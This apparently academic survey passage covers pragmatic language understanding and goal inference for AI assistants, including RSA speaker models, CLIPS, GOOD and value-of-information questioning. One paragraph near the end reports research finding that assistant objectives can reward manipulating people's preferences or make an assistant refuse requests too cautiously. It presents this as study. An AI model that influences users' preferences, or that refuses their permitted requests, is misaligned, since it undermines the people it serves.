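Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, included this question in their model of the speaker. The speaker advises a listener who picks one of three mushrooms at each patch. The listener visits H patches, but the speaker sees only the first and can send only one message. H is the speaker's *horizon*, and a longer horizon means the listener acts more independently.

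An *instruction* names a mushroom, such as the spotted red one. A literal listener takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "green is +2". The speaker chooses messages according to the average reward that the listener will earn:

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future,

where U_present is the expected reward in the patch the speaker can see and U_future is the average over all possible patches. With H = 1 only the visible patch counts, and as H grows it matters less and less.

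The best message depends on the horizon, as a small calculation shows. In Sumers and colleagues' setting, a mushroom's value is its colour value plus its texture value. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. Suppose the first patch has three red mushrooms, one of each texture, and the listener always takes whichever looks best given the message, breaking ties at random.

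| Message | First patch | Average later patch | Total, H = 1 | Total, H = 2 | Total, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.93 |
| "Green is +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 1.29 | 3.86 |

With one patch, the instruction and the description of spots are equally good. With two patches, describing spots is best because it also helps with other spotted mushrooms. With four, the speaker should talk about green, even though nothing green is in sight.

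Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated speakers over all 84 possible first patches. At H = 1, instructions earned the highest possible average reward, 1.75. At long horizons, speakers who could use either kind of message chose only descriptions. The advantage of instructions at short horizons grew when patches held more mushrooms, because one feature is then less likely to identify the best one. Instructions are therefore better when the speaker will also be present for the next decision, and descriptions are better when the listener will be alone. A description can also warn of a poisonous mushroom the listener hasn't yet encountered.

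All this concerns a listener who takes messages literally. A pragmatic listener can also learn preferences from an instruction, by asking which values of θ would have led the speaker to give it. The answer depends on the horizon. "Take the spotted red one", from someone thinking only about this patch, shows that this mushroom is the best of three and little else. If the listener doesn't know H, it can infer H and θ together:

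L₁(θ | s, u) ∝ Σ_H S₁(u | θ, s, H) · P(H) · P(θ).

The kind of message is itself a clue, because speakers with short horizons favour instructions and those with long horizons favour descriptions.

To test whether people behave this way, Sumers and colleagues asked participants to guide tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The participants knew the value of every feature and chose each message from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. The 99 participants who passed the comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to the others, as the model predicts.

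The researchers then gave the 2,772 messages to different simulated listeners and measured the average reward each would earn in a later patch. The literal listener earned 0.79, and the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. A listener told the true horizon earned slightly less, 0.93, apparently because participants didn't follow the speaker model exactly. When the listeners also learned from their own experience, receiving a message made more difference than how they interpreted it. Over 25 choices, regret was 12.14 with no message, 10.23 for the literal listener and 9.55 for the listener that inferred the horizon.

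Pragmatic inference raised the average reward by 0.42 for each instruction but lowered it by 0.07 for each description. The speaker in the model cares only about the listener's reward, so it will say that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1 if the exaggeration leads to better choices. A listener who expects this doesn't fully trust the stated value. The participants almost always told the truth, so this distrust was a mistake. Based on these figures, a listener who interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener in the study did.

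A pragmatic listener can also do badly by assuming the wrong horizon. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which speakers thought only about the visible patch while pragmatic listeners assumed that they were looking further ahead. These listeners generalised too much and did worse than a literal listener. Listeners that inferred the horizon avoided this problem but drew more cautious conclusions. The effect was milder in the experiment with people, where a listener that always assumed a horizon of four earned 0.91 and one that always assumed a horizon of one earned 0.83. Both did better on average than the literal listener.

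### Which other words could the speaker have used?

A pragmatic listener needs a list of the messages that the speaker could have sent, and its conclusions can depend heavily on that list. Suppose the speaker in the hotel example can also say "hotel, no parking", which is as short as "hotel with parking" and true only of the other intent. Both kinds of speaker now have a more precise alternative to "hotel", so they are equally likely to say just "hotel". A listener who hears it therefore assigns each intent its prior probability of 1/2, whatever α is.

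Degen notes that RSA does not include a theory of alternatives, so researchers are free to choose them. She also describes how a cost term can preserve some inferences. "Some" can still suggest "not all" when the speaker could have said "some but not all", because the longer phrase takes more effort. The cost term doesn't help in the hotel example, where the two precise phrases are equally long. A listener could instead take into account how often people use each phrase, but would need to know those frequencies. If people were a tenth as ready to say "hotel, no parking" as either of the other phrases, the probability of "no parking wanted" at α = 1 would rise back to about 0.71.

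The experiments on preferences kept the list of alternative messages short. Participants in *How to talk so AI will learn* chose from 25 messages. Those in the flight game could write anything, but Lin and colleagues compared each message only with short ones from their training data that contained no digits. The alternatives therefore could not include a message like "i like the flight that is $64", which one user wrote. A longer list requires more computation, and Goodman and Frank warn that the calculation can become impractical as the number of messages or possible meanings grows.

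Researchers have since used language models to produce the list of alternatives. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a study of figurative language, had a model write 50 alternatives for each situation and used the probability it gave to each to estimate how likely people were to say it. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested language models as speakers that tried to convey a target value to a listener model. Adding RSA improved their messages, and the best models did better with 32 alternatives than with 10.

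Generating alternatives now seems easier than judging them. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes systems in which language models propose alternatives, language models evaluate them, and fixed rules make the final choice. The systems were highly accurate, and the proposed alternatives suited the task. The evaluators gave good intuitive judgements but were less reliable on the formal quantities that theories of pragmatics use. This is a concern for an assistant built on RSA, because its belief about the user depends on such quantities.

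The basic formulas also leave out some features of ordinary language. Someone who complains that a kettle cost a thousand dollars is probably expressing annoyance rather than reporting the price. The basic model cannot represent this, since its speaker never says anything false. Goodman and Frank describe an extension in which the listener infers both what the speaker is talking about and what they mean, much as Sumers and colleagues' listener infers the horizon. People also spread their meaning over several turns. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which applies RSA to requests for information from a database, draws on older research showing that speakers often begin with a minimal description and add detail only as the listener needs it. An omission from the first message is then weaker evidence of what the speaker wants, because they may plan to add the missing detail later.

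How much an omission reveals also depends on the speaker. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three language models on instructions from two speakers who left out information equally often, but one speaker's omissions were safer to fill in from context than the other's. Two of the models reported different confidence for the two speakers, but only when they had to fill in missing information. When asked about the speakers, however, all three models wrongly attributed the difference to one speaker leaving out information more often.

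## Reading instructions together with actions

People often give instructions in the middle of a task and rely on what they are doing to make their meaning clear. Someone who has just put three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" presumably wants three of each, although they didn't say how many. The words also clarify the actions. The person might have wanted only plates on the table, but the request shows that they want cutlery as well.

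Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that uses both instructions and actions as evidence. Their method is called cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). Inverse planning means reasoning back from someone's behaviour to the goal that would explain it.

### A human who plans for two

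In Fisac and colleagues' model, the human and the robot each had to reason about how the other was reasoning, which takes a lot of computation. CLIPS avoids this with a simpler model of the human. In this model, the human works out one plan for both players, follows their own part, expects the assistant to follow the rest, and occasionally says some of the plan aloud.

The human starts with a goal g, which is the intent θ of this game. For that goal they compute a joint policy π, which gives the probability of each pair of actions:

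π(aᴴ, aᴿ | s) ∝ exp(−β · Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ)).

Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal if the players start with those two actions, so lower-cost routes are more likely. CLIPS places a probability distribution over 33 possible values of the human's rationality β.

To model what the human might say, CLIPS simulates the plan some way ahead. It keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and drops ordinary steps. It then takes a random selection of at most three or four of these and writes them as a formal command c, for example "hand over a key, where the key is blue". A language model that has seen 12 to 18 sample translations supplies P(u | c), the probability that someone would express this command in the words u that the assistant heard. Several commands could lie behind the same sentence, so CLIPS adds them up:

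P(u | s, π) = Σ_c P(u | c) · P(c | s, π).

The language model only estimates how likely a given command is to be worded as a particular sentence, and the planner infers the goal.

This speaker is cruder than the one in the Rational Speech Acts model, because it mentions a random part of the plan rather than the most informative part. As a result, CLIPS infers little from what the human leaves out. In one test problem, the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach their goal, and CLIPS fetches both.

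### How words and actions move the belief

After each step, CLIPS updates its belief about the goal and the plan by Bayes' rule:

b′(g, π) ∝ b(g, π) · P(u | s, π) · P(aᴴ | s, π).

If the human says nothing, the middle factor is the probability of staying silent. The last factor covers the human's action but not the assistant's. Earlier models of cooperation included both, which can mislead an assistant about its own role. For example, an assistant that has not yet moved might treat its inaction as part of the joint plan and conclude that the human wants something that requires no help.

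One of the test problems comes from Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze game in which the human wants one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block the way to many of the gems, and each key opens one door of its own colour. The human takes a few steps and says, "Can you pass me the red key?" There are three red keys. CLIPS infers that the human wants the yellow gem and picks up Key 2, the red key that helps them reach it. An assistant that took the request literally might bring Key 1 or Key 4, the other red keys.

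To illustrate the update with invented numbers, suppose people who want the yellow or red gem are nine times as likely to make this request as people who want either of the other two. Suppose also that people who want the yellow or blue gem are six times as likely to take the steps the human has taken as people who want either of the other two.

| Gem | Before any evidence | Words only | Actions only | Both |
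|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The words alone fit yellow and red equally well, and the actions alone fit yellow and blue equally well, so only yellow fits both. The order of the evidence doesn't matter, because each piece multiplies the weights.

The real averages follow the same pattern. Over 30 maze problems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method gave the right gem an average probability of 0.25 at the start, which rose to 0.31 with actions only, 0.55 with words only and 0.74 with both. Using both raised the probability by more than the sum of the two separate gains.

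Multiplying the two likelihoods is correct only if the plan accounts for everything the words and actions have in common. Suppose a person says "I'm getting the red key" and then walks to it. If two routes to the goal are equally good and only one uses that key, the assistant learns almost nothing new from the walk, since the person has already announced it. An assistant that treats the statement and the walk as independent signs of the goal counts the same fact twice and becomes too confident.

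### Choosing how to help

CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting the cost under each plan by its estimate of that plan's probability. The chosen action may not be the best one for the most likely goal. In another maze problem, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS estimates that the blue gem is a more likely goal than the green one, and Door 2 is the quicker way to the blue gem, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS opens Door 3, which leads to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested an assistant that picked one goal at random, weighted by its estimated probability, and acted on that goal. This assistant opened Door 2 about 66% of the time.

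The rule scores each action as though the assistant will know the true goal from the next step on, so it assigns no value to learning more about the goal. CLIPS also cannot speak, so it cannot ask which red key the human means.

### Results in the maze and the simulated home

Besides the maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the assistant had to choose among 6 to 12 goals, such as laying the table for different numbers of people. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions. They also tested two assistants that used a language model to turn the request into a command and then carried it out literally. When several objects fitted the command, one assistant chose at random and the other chose whichever was quickest to deal with. They also gave the maze problems to GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at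 the time, with the same rules that human participants received.

The table gives the maze results. Precision is the share of an assistant's chosen keys or doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right keys or doors that it chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS.

| Method | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
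| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, quickest object | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, random object | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

In VirtualHome, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for words only and 0.25 for actions only.

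The human figures come from 100 people, who each judged which gems the player might want and what the robot should do in 15 maze problems. CLIPS's answers correlated with their average answers at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for assistance. The typical participant's answers correlated less closely with the average, at 0.85 and 0.87. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier model by the same group as an outside observer of a human-robot team. That model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.96. In that study, instructions quickly narrowed down the goal, and later actions settled what was still unclear.

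In CLIPS too, the instruction seems to help largely by letting the assistant infer the goal sooner. In the main tests, the assistant stopped updating its belief once it had heard the instruction. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it keep learning from the human's later moves, the actions-only version's precision in the maze rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS. An assistant that can keep watching will often work out the goal without an instruction, but by then the human may have done some of the work the assistant could have done.

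These tests show that CLIPS interprets requests much as people do. They are weaker evidence that its model of how people speak is accurate, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, drawing on exploratory studies of how people communicate, and a simulated human following a joint plan carried out the rest of each task. In the one maze problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, the human had taken an inefficient route, and the assistant confidently did the wrong thing.

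### What newer language models change

The language models in these experiments are long out of date. By January 2024, OpenAI had shut down the model that scored sentences in the maze, so nobody can reproduce those results exactly. The comparison with GPT-4V is the most outdated. GPT-4V saw only the final frame of each animation, overlooked which doors blocked which gems, and sometimes named keys that did not exist. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do without a planner.

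The comparison between words, actions and both is more reliable, because all three versions used the same planner and the two that used words had the same language model. A newer model would probably handle a wider range of phrasing, but it would not necessarily give better probabilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because that training can make a model overconfident about which sentence comes next.

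### Playing with real partners in Gnomes at Night

CLIPS had a simulated partner. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) instead recruited 150 people to play Gnomes at Night, a board game in which two players take turns moving one piece through a maze to a treasure. Each player sees different walls, and only one of them sees the treasure. Participants played five rounds with another person, with an agent that could send and receive messages, or with a mute agent that used the same planner.

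The communicating agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reduce each message to one of nine labels, such as "left", "reject" or "inquiry". It used labels for moves only to break ties between moves that the planner rated equally. People paired with this agent still needed fewer turns than those with the mute agent in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The exception was the fifth round, where a long wall cut off the treasure and messages about a single move did not help. Pairs of humans were more efficient overall than people with either agent, and did far better in the fifth round.

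The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from understanding the human and how much came from talking to them, because the communicating agent also told its partner about walls. The agent sent about 18 messages per round and the human sent 9, while people playing together sent about 7 each.

Using language also introduced errors. In a separate test on conversations between human players, the language model chose the right label 74% of the time. That was better than the 53% it managed when predicting the next move directly, but the agent treated every refusal as proof of a wall and so inferred walls that did not exist. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, concluded that an agent should learn about the maze from its partner's actions rather than their messages. Their new agent inferred walls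 from the partner's moves and used messages, which were now marked paths rather than sentences, only as requests. In a study with 18 people and 54 games per agent, it succeeded in three more games (5.56 percentage points) than an agent that considered one requested move at a time.

One way to handle unreliable words is to ignore them. This makes sense for learning where walls are, since a successful move proves that the way is open. For inferring goals, it would discard the more informative evidence, at least in the CLIPS tests. An assistant can instead use Bayes' rule to treat a message as evidence that may be wrong, so that later actions can correct a misreading.

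### What the designer has to supply

CLIPS needs a lot of information in advance. Its designers described both worlds in a formal planning language that lists every object, action and effect. They also decided which actions people would mention, wrote four possible sets of action costs for the players in the maze, and derived a formula by hand to estimate costs in VirtualHome.

CLIPS then computes a policy for each goal it has been given and scores the human's sentence against every command that the policy could produce. This is manageable with four gems, but the number of commands grows quickly. Ten actions worth mentioning give 175 combinations of up to three, and 40 give 10,700, before the program discards the unlikely ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the approach breaks down when there are too many goals, plans or commands, and suggest sampling the likely ones instead.

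More recent systems use language models for some of this work. In *AutoToM* (2025) and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes the hypotheses and estimates the probabilities that inverse planning needs. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human-Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something when each sees the target from a different side. The robot still needs a list of candidate targets. For each candidate, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares the prediction with what they did.

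In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much such advance knowledge helps. Their cooking robot hears a vague preference, such as something sweet for breakfast, and watches the person start to cook. In 967 simulated sessions without clarifying questions, it made an average of 4.90 mistakes when it had to think of possible dishes itself. A robot that used only actions averaged 11.75, and one that used only dialogue, with Ma and colleagues' method, averaged 13.44. The robot that used both named the right dish only slightly more often than the dialogue-only robot (57.5% against 56.7%), so part of its advantage probably came from planning several steps ahead, which the dialogue-only robot did not do.

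Giving the robot a list of the 30 possible recipes cut its mistakes from 4.90 to 1.92. Adding a library of 10,000 action sequences for preparing each recipe reduced mistakes further, to 0.12. Even without the list and the library, the robot relied on a formal description of the kitchen, and in trials on real hardware it took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

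## Goals that cannot be listed in advance

CLIPS started from a list of possible goals, and Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot did much better when it had such a list. But people who can speak freely can ask for things that no designer thought to list.

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the intents the assistant already considers. A missing intent starts at zero and stays there, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The assistant also gets no sign that anything is missing. Suppose it thinks a person wants either a chocolate cake or a carrot cake, both made with butter, and considers the two equally likely. The person then says "nothing with dairy". If someone who wanted the chocolate cake would say this one time in 500, and someone who wanted the carrot cake one time in 1,000, the assistant's belief in the chocolate cake rises to 2/3. It rises even though both people would be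 very unlikely to say this, because the update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods.

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a hypothesis that covers every goal not on the list. A language model role-plays a person with each candidate goal, and the probability it gives to the user's words becomes the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The model also role-plays a person with no stated goal. If that person would say "nothing with dairy" one time in 100, this "unspecified" goal has a probability of 10/13, or about 0.77. Whenever the unspecified goal is the most probable, the method prompts the model to propose new goals.

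People seem to handle long lists in a similar way, by thinking of a few candidates and dropping those that don't fit. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) had 100 people watch a player stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. The 9 to 11 blocks could spell between about 150 and 800 words. Someone who sees "ink" may think of "pink", but will drop it if the player puts a "t" on top of the "p". A model that proposed words from the partly built stacks, then discarded those that made the player's moves irrational, matched people's guesses slightly better than one that considered every word. The match was closest when the model kept only two guesses at a time.

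### A set of goals that changes

Ma and colleagues then built the open-ended list into the game itself. Their *Open-Universe Assistance Game* replaces the single intent θ with a set of goals Gₜ, each written as a sentence. The name comes from planning problems in which the agent does not know in advance how many objects exist. The set of goals is part of the state, alongside the state of the world, and the transition rule gives the probabilities of both the next world state and the next set. Goals can therefore appear, change or disappear at any step. The shared reward is the number of current goals that the world satisfies:

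R(s, Gₜ) = Σ_{g ∈ Gₜ} 1[s satisfies g].

In the cake example, the person starts with one goal, "buy cake ingredients". During the conversation, this becomes "vanilla cake for 12". When the assistant asks a question, the person adds "no dairy", and later names particular brands. As items go into the cart, the goals they satisfy are removed from the set. "No dairy" has to stay until the end, since the next item could violate it.

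Counting goals makes the reward depend on how someone words them. A request for "a dairy-free vanilla cake for 12" counts as one goal, or as three if it is split into "vanilla", "no dairy" and "serves 12". The count also gives an allergy no more weight than a favourite brand. A designer could add weights, but the assistant would then have to infer the weights from the conversation too.

### How GOOD keeps track of the goals

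Exact inference over every possible set of sentences is infeasible. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), approximates it with language models, without any guarantee of finding the best answer. Like REVOIR, which keeps a weighted set of possible intents, GOOD works with a limited number of candidates. Each candidate is a list of up to eight goals that together describe what the person might want. GOOD starts with only a placeholder, which stands for any list the model has not yet proposed.

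After each round of conversation, a language model reads the transcript and proposes a few new lists. The lists can be vague or specific, and can include things the person only implied. The model is then prompted again to identify lists to remove because they are irrelevant, unsafe or too similar to others.

GOOD then samples 30% of the possible pairs of remaining lists and uses a model to choose the list in each pair that better represents what the person wants. The chosen list gets 2 wins, and the other gets 2 losses. If the model rates the two lists equally likely, each gets 1 win. If it rates them equally unlikely, each gets 1 loss.

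These scores define a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a success rate. With α = wins + 1 and β = losses + 1,

mean = α / (α + β), variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)].

GOOD treats a list as certain if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance at most 0.02. Another model receives this information and chooses whether to act on the certain lists, ask about the others, or do both. In a simpler version of GOOD, a model just picks the most likely list.

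Suppose a person has asked for a vanilla cake for 12 and now says "no dairy". To keep the example small, GOOD compares every pair of four candidates.

| Candidate | Wins | Losses | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cake for 12, with oat milk | 6 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.012 |
| Placeholder | 4 | 2 | 0.625 | 0.026 |
| Vanilla cake for 12, with butter | 0 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| Chocolate cake for 12, with oat milk | 0 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.015 |

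The first list beats all the others. The placeholder beats the last two, which the model scores as equally unlikely. Only the first list passes both thresholds, so the assistant can start shopping for it. GOOD's default settings remove the last two because their loss scores have reached 5.

A list's mean estimates how often it beats the other candidates, not how likely it is to be right, so a mediocre list can score well against poor ones. The variance can also be misleading, because it shrinks with every comparison even if the person has said nothing new. After one vague request, a model could propose 20 lists and compare them until one counted as certain, and the assistant would then act when it should have asked a question.

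### Finding the right candidate

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. In the first test, the candidates were four rewordings of each of the five answers, so the right answer was always among them. Pairwise comparison picked it every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for a probability distribution over all 20 candidates, gave the right answer only 56% to 63% of the time.

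In the second test, a model had to generate ten candidates from the question alone. Pairwise comparison fell to 33%, or 10 of 30 questions. The other ranking methods scored between 27% and 34%, and a model that answered the question directly scored 37%. With so few questions, these differences amount to one to three answers.

A method can pick the right goal only if that goal is among the candidates. If pairwise comparison were as reliable on generated candidates as on rewordings, a score of 33% would mean that the right answer was among the ten candidates about a third of the time. The bottleneck would then be proposing goals rather than ranking them. But generated candidates may also be harder to tell apart than rewordings, and answers to multiple-choice questions only roughly reflect what a user wants.

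Language models also have trouble naming hidden goals when every possible goal can be listed. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests this in five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. In each problem, a human typically has four or five goals but has told the robot about only two of them. A language model sees those two goals and the plan the human expects the robot to follow, and has to name all the human's goals. The plan is a useful clue, although the human is partly mistaken about the state of the world.

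Sikes and Sreedharan first asked the models to name the goals straight away, and none asked a question. In a second experiment, they told the models to ask questions, had another language model answer as the human, and then asked for the goals again. The table shows how often two of the models named every goal without adding a wrong one. The prompts were the same except for the answers.

| Domain | Gemma 4 26B, before | Gemma 4 26B, after | Qwen3.5 27B, before | Qwen3.5 27B, after |
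|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Before asking questions, Gemma found between 30% and 49% of the hidden goals, depending on the domain, and Qwen found between 44% and 75%. After asking them, Gemma found more of the goals in every domain, while Qwen found more only in Blocksworld. But the share of answers with at least one wrong goal also rose, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

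This is weak evidence against asking real people. Most of the questions were about the plan, but the simulated human had seen only the goals. It sometimes gave false answers, for example that the robot's list was already complete, and at other times gave away the whole list of goals. Both models are also small compared with the best available. Still, the results show that a model can invent goals as well as miss them, so an open-ended method needs good pruning as well as good proposals.

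### Shopping, household and coding tests

Ma and colleagues tested the full GOOD method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot, and two coding tasks (writing Python functions and fixing reported bugs). GPT-4o-mini played the users from written profiles. The two comparison assistants kept no list of goals; one used the whole conversation and the other used a summary of it.

In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both comparison assistants on the finished cart, actions or code, at a slightly higher cost per round. The gaps were larger in the household and coding tests, where fewer outcomes were acceptable. But GOOD had more chances to do well, because it had seven configurations and each comparison assistant had one. It also usually took more rounds, so some of its advantage may have come from longer conversations rather than from tracking goals.

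Language models scored the carts, and their instructions could allow high scores despite serious mistakes. For example, one simulated user, Zoe, is allergic to nuts, but a cart with everything she needs and a packet of almonds would still get 8 out of 10.

To check the scores, Ma and colleagues had people rate some of the results, using the same instructions given to a model judge. The table shows the average ratings of the carts and the robot's actions as percentages.

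| Assistant | Grocery, people | Grocery, model | Household, people | Household, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 65 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
| GOOD, pairwise comparison | 75 | 82 | 63 | 76 |
| GOOD, simpler version | 77 | 84 | 62 | 48 |

The correlation between people's ratings and the model's was 0.99 for grocery shopping and 0.85 for the household, but each figure comes from only three pairs of averages. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.85, positive or negative, about 35% of the time. The people's own ratings are better evidence. People preferred both versions of GOOD to the assistant that used the whole conversation, by 10 to 12 points for grocery shopping and 18 to 20 for the household. The model judge was less reliable at telling the two versions of GOOD apart, and when rating the conversations, it ranked them in the opposite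 order to people in both domains.

GOOD's large lead in interpretability is weak evidence that its lists are useful. The judge scored how well it could trace each action to the assistant's stated goals, and was told to treat a lack of visible goals as a failure. The comparison assistants had no visible goals, so they were bound to score badly, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Testing whether people can use the lists to spot and correct mistakes would be more informative, but Ma and colleagues leave this to future work.

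The tests also did not cover users whose goals change. Each simulated user had a fixed profile and was told not to reveal its preferences too quickly. GOOD's lists changed because the assistant learned more about the user, not because the user's preferences changed.

### If preferences form during the conversation

Ma and colleagues let the set of goals change partly because psychologists have found that people often construct preferences when asked about them, rather than recalling them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, saw signs of this when they asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading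 an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues built simulated shoppers who learn in this way. An assistant can find out a shopper's budget by asking, but the shopper may need to see examples before having a view on style, and may need an explanation before having one on fabric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when given all the preferences at the start. When it instead had up to five turns of conversation with the shoppers, they chose the right product only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested volunteered explanations of technical features. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example products with complete ones raised its success rate from 36% to 46%.

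Each of Saracay and colleagues' simulated shoppers has a target product from the start, and its features determine every preference the shopper can form, although the paper calls this process constructing preferences. Kim and colleagues say their simulated users discover intents rather than construct them, because an assistant can only bring out what a user is already disposed to want. In both models, the assistant still has a fixed θ to estimate. It also has to estimate how much of θ the person is aware of, since that determines which questions they can answer.

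If the conversation creates the preference, there may be no θ to find beforehand. Suppose someone has never compared plant milks. They have a 70% chance of settling on oat milk if the assistant first shows them a recipe that uses it, but only a 30% chance if the first recipe uses coconut milk. Before the conversation, there is no single probability that this person will want oat milk. The assistant can estimate both percentages, but these are predictions about the effects of its own messages. They also aren't enough to decide which recipe to show first, because the person may be equally happy either way.

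Preferences can also change after they have formed. This may be uncommon within a short task. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal in only 4 of 75 conversations in their study with people. Over longer periods, an assistant has to notice when an old statement no longer holds. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with simulated histories. Given about 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-6 Astra picked the user's current preference 28.5% of the time and the earlier one 29.5% of the time. A Gemini 4 model did better, at 63.5% and 19.5%. Neither model improved when it got only about 5,300 tokens that implied the change, so length was not the main problem.

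Even an assistant that tracked every change would need to know which preferences to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Refusing could hold her to a choice she has good reason to abandon, but complying would make her earlier instruction pointless. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either reward the assistant for influencing people in undesirable ways or make it too cautious to be useful. The Open-Universe Assistance Game counts only the goals in the set at each moment, so Alice's rule about unhealthy food stops affecting the reward once she drops it.

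## When to ask, when to act and when to wait for a correction

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can ask a question, act on its best guess, or act and let the person correct it. An assistance game needs no separate rule for choosing between these, because asking a question is an action like any other. Asking takes some effort from the person and adds no reward by itself, but the answer may lead the assistant to a better action. An assistant that maximises the shared reward asks when it expects that improvement to outweigh the effort.

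### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents. Let U(θ, a) be the reward for taking the final action a when the intent is θ. With belief b, the best the assistant can expect from acting now is

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a).

A question q can receive different answers y, each of which would change the belief to some b_y. The value of the question is

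VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, b) · V(b_y) − V(b).

If asking a question lowers the reward by c, the assistant asks the question q with the highest VoI(q) − c, where VoI(q) is the value of information, the expected gain in reward from learning the answer. If VoI(q) − c is zero or less for every question, the assistant acts without asking.

If asking carries no penalty, the value of information is never negative. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive this from the fact that the assistant's possible new beliefs, averaged over the answers, equal its current belief. An assistant that ignored the answer would therefore expect the same reward as before, and being free to change its action cannot lower that expectation. The proof assumes that the assistant predicts answers with the right probabilities and updates by Bayes' rule. Language models only approximate this, so a pointless question can lower their expected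 reward.

The value of a question also depends on what is at stake. Dong and colleagues used a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10. If a question would raise the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, it is worth 0.05 points for the animal and 0.5 for the disease. With a penalty of 0.1 points per question, the assistant should ask only about the disease. A rule such as "ask until you are 90% confident" treats the two cases alike, so designers have to tune the threshold for each task. Dong and colleagues' method needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across four tasks with different penalties for asking.

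### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

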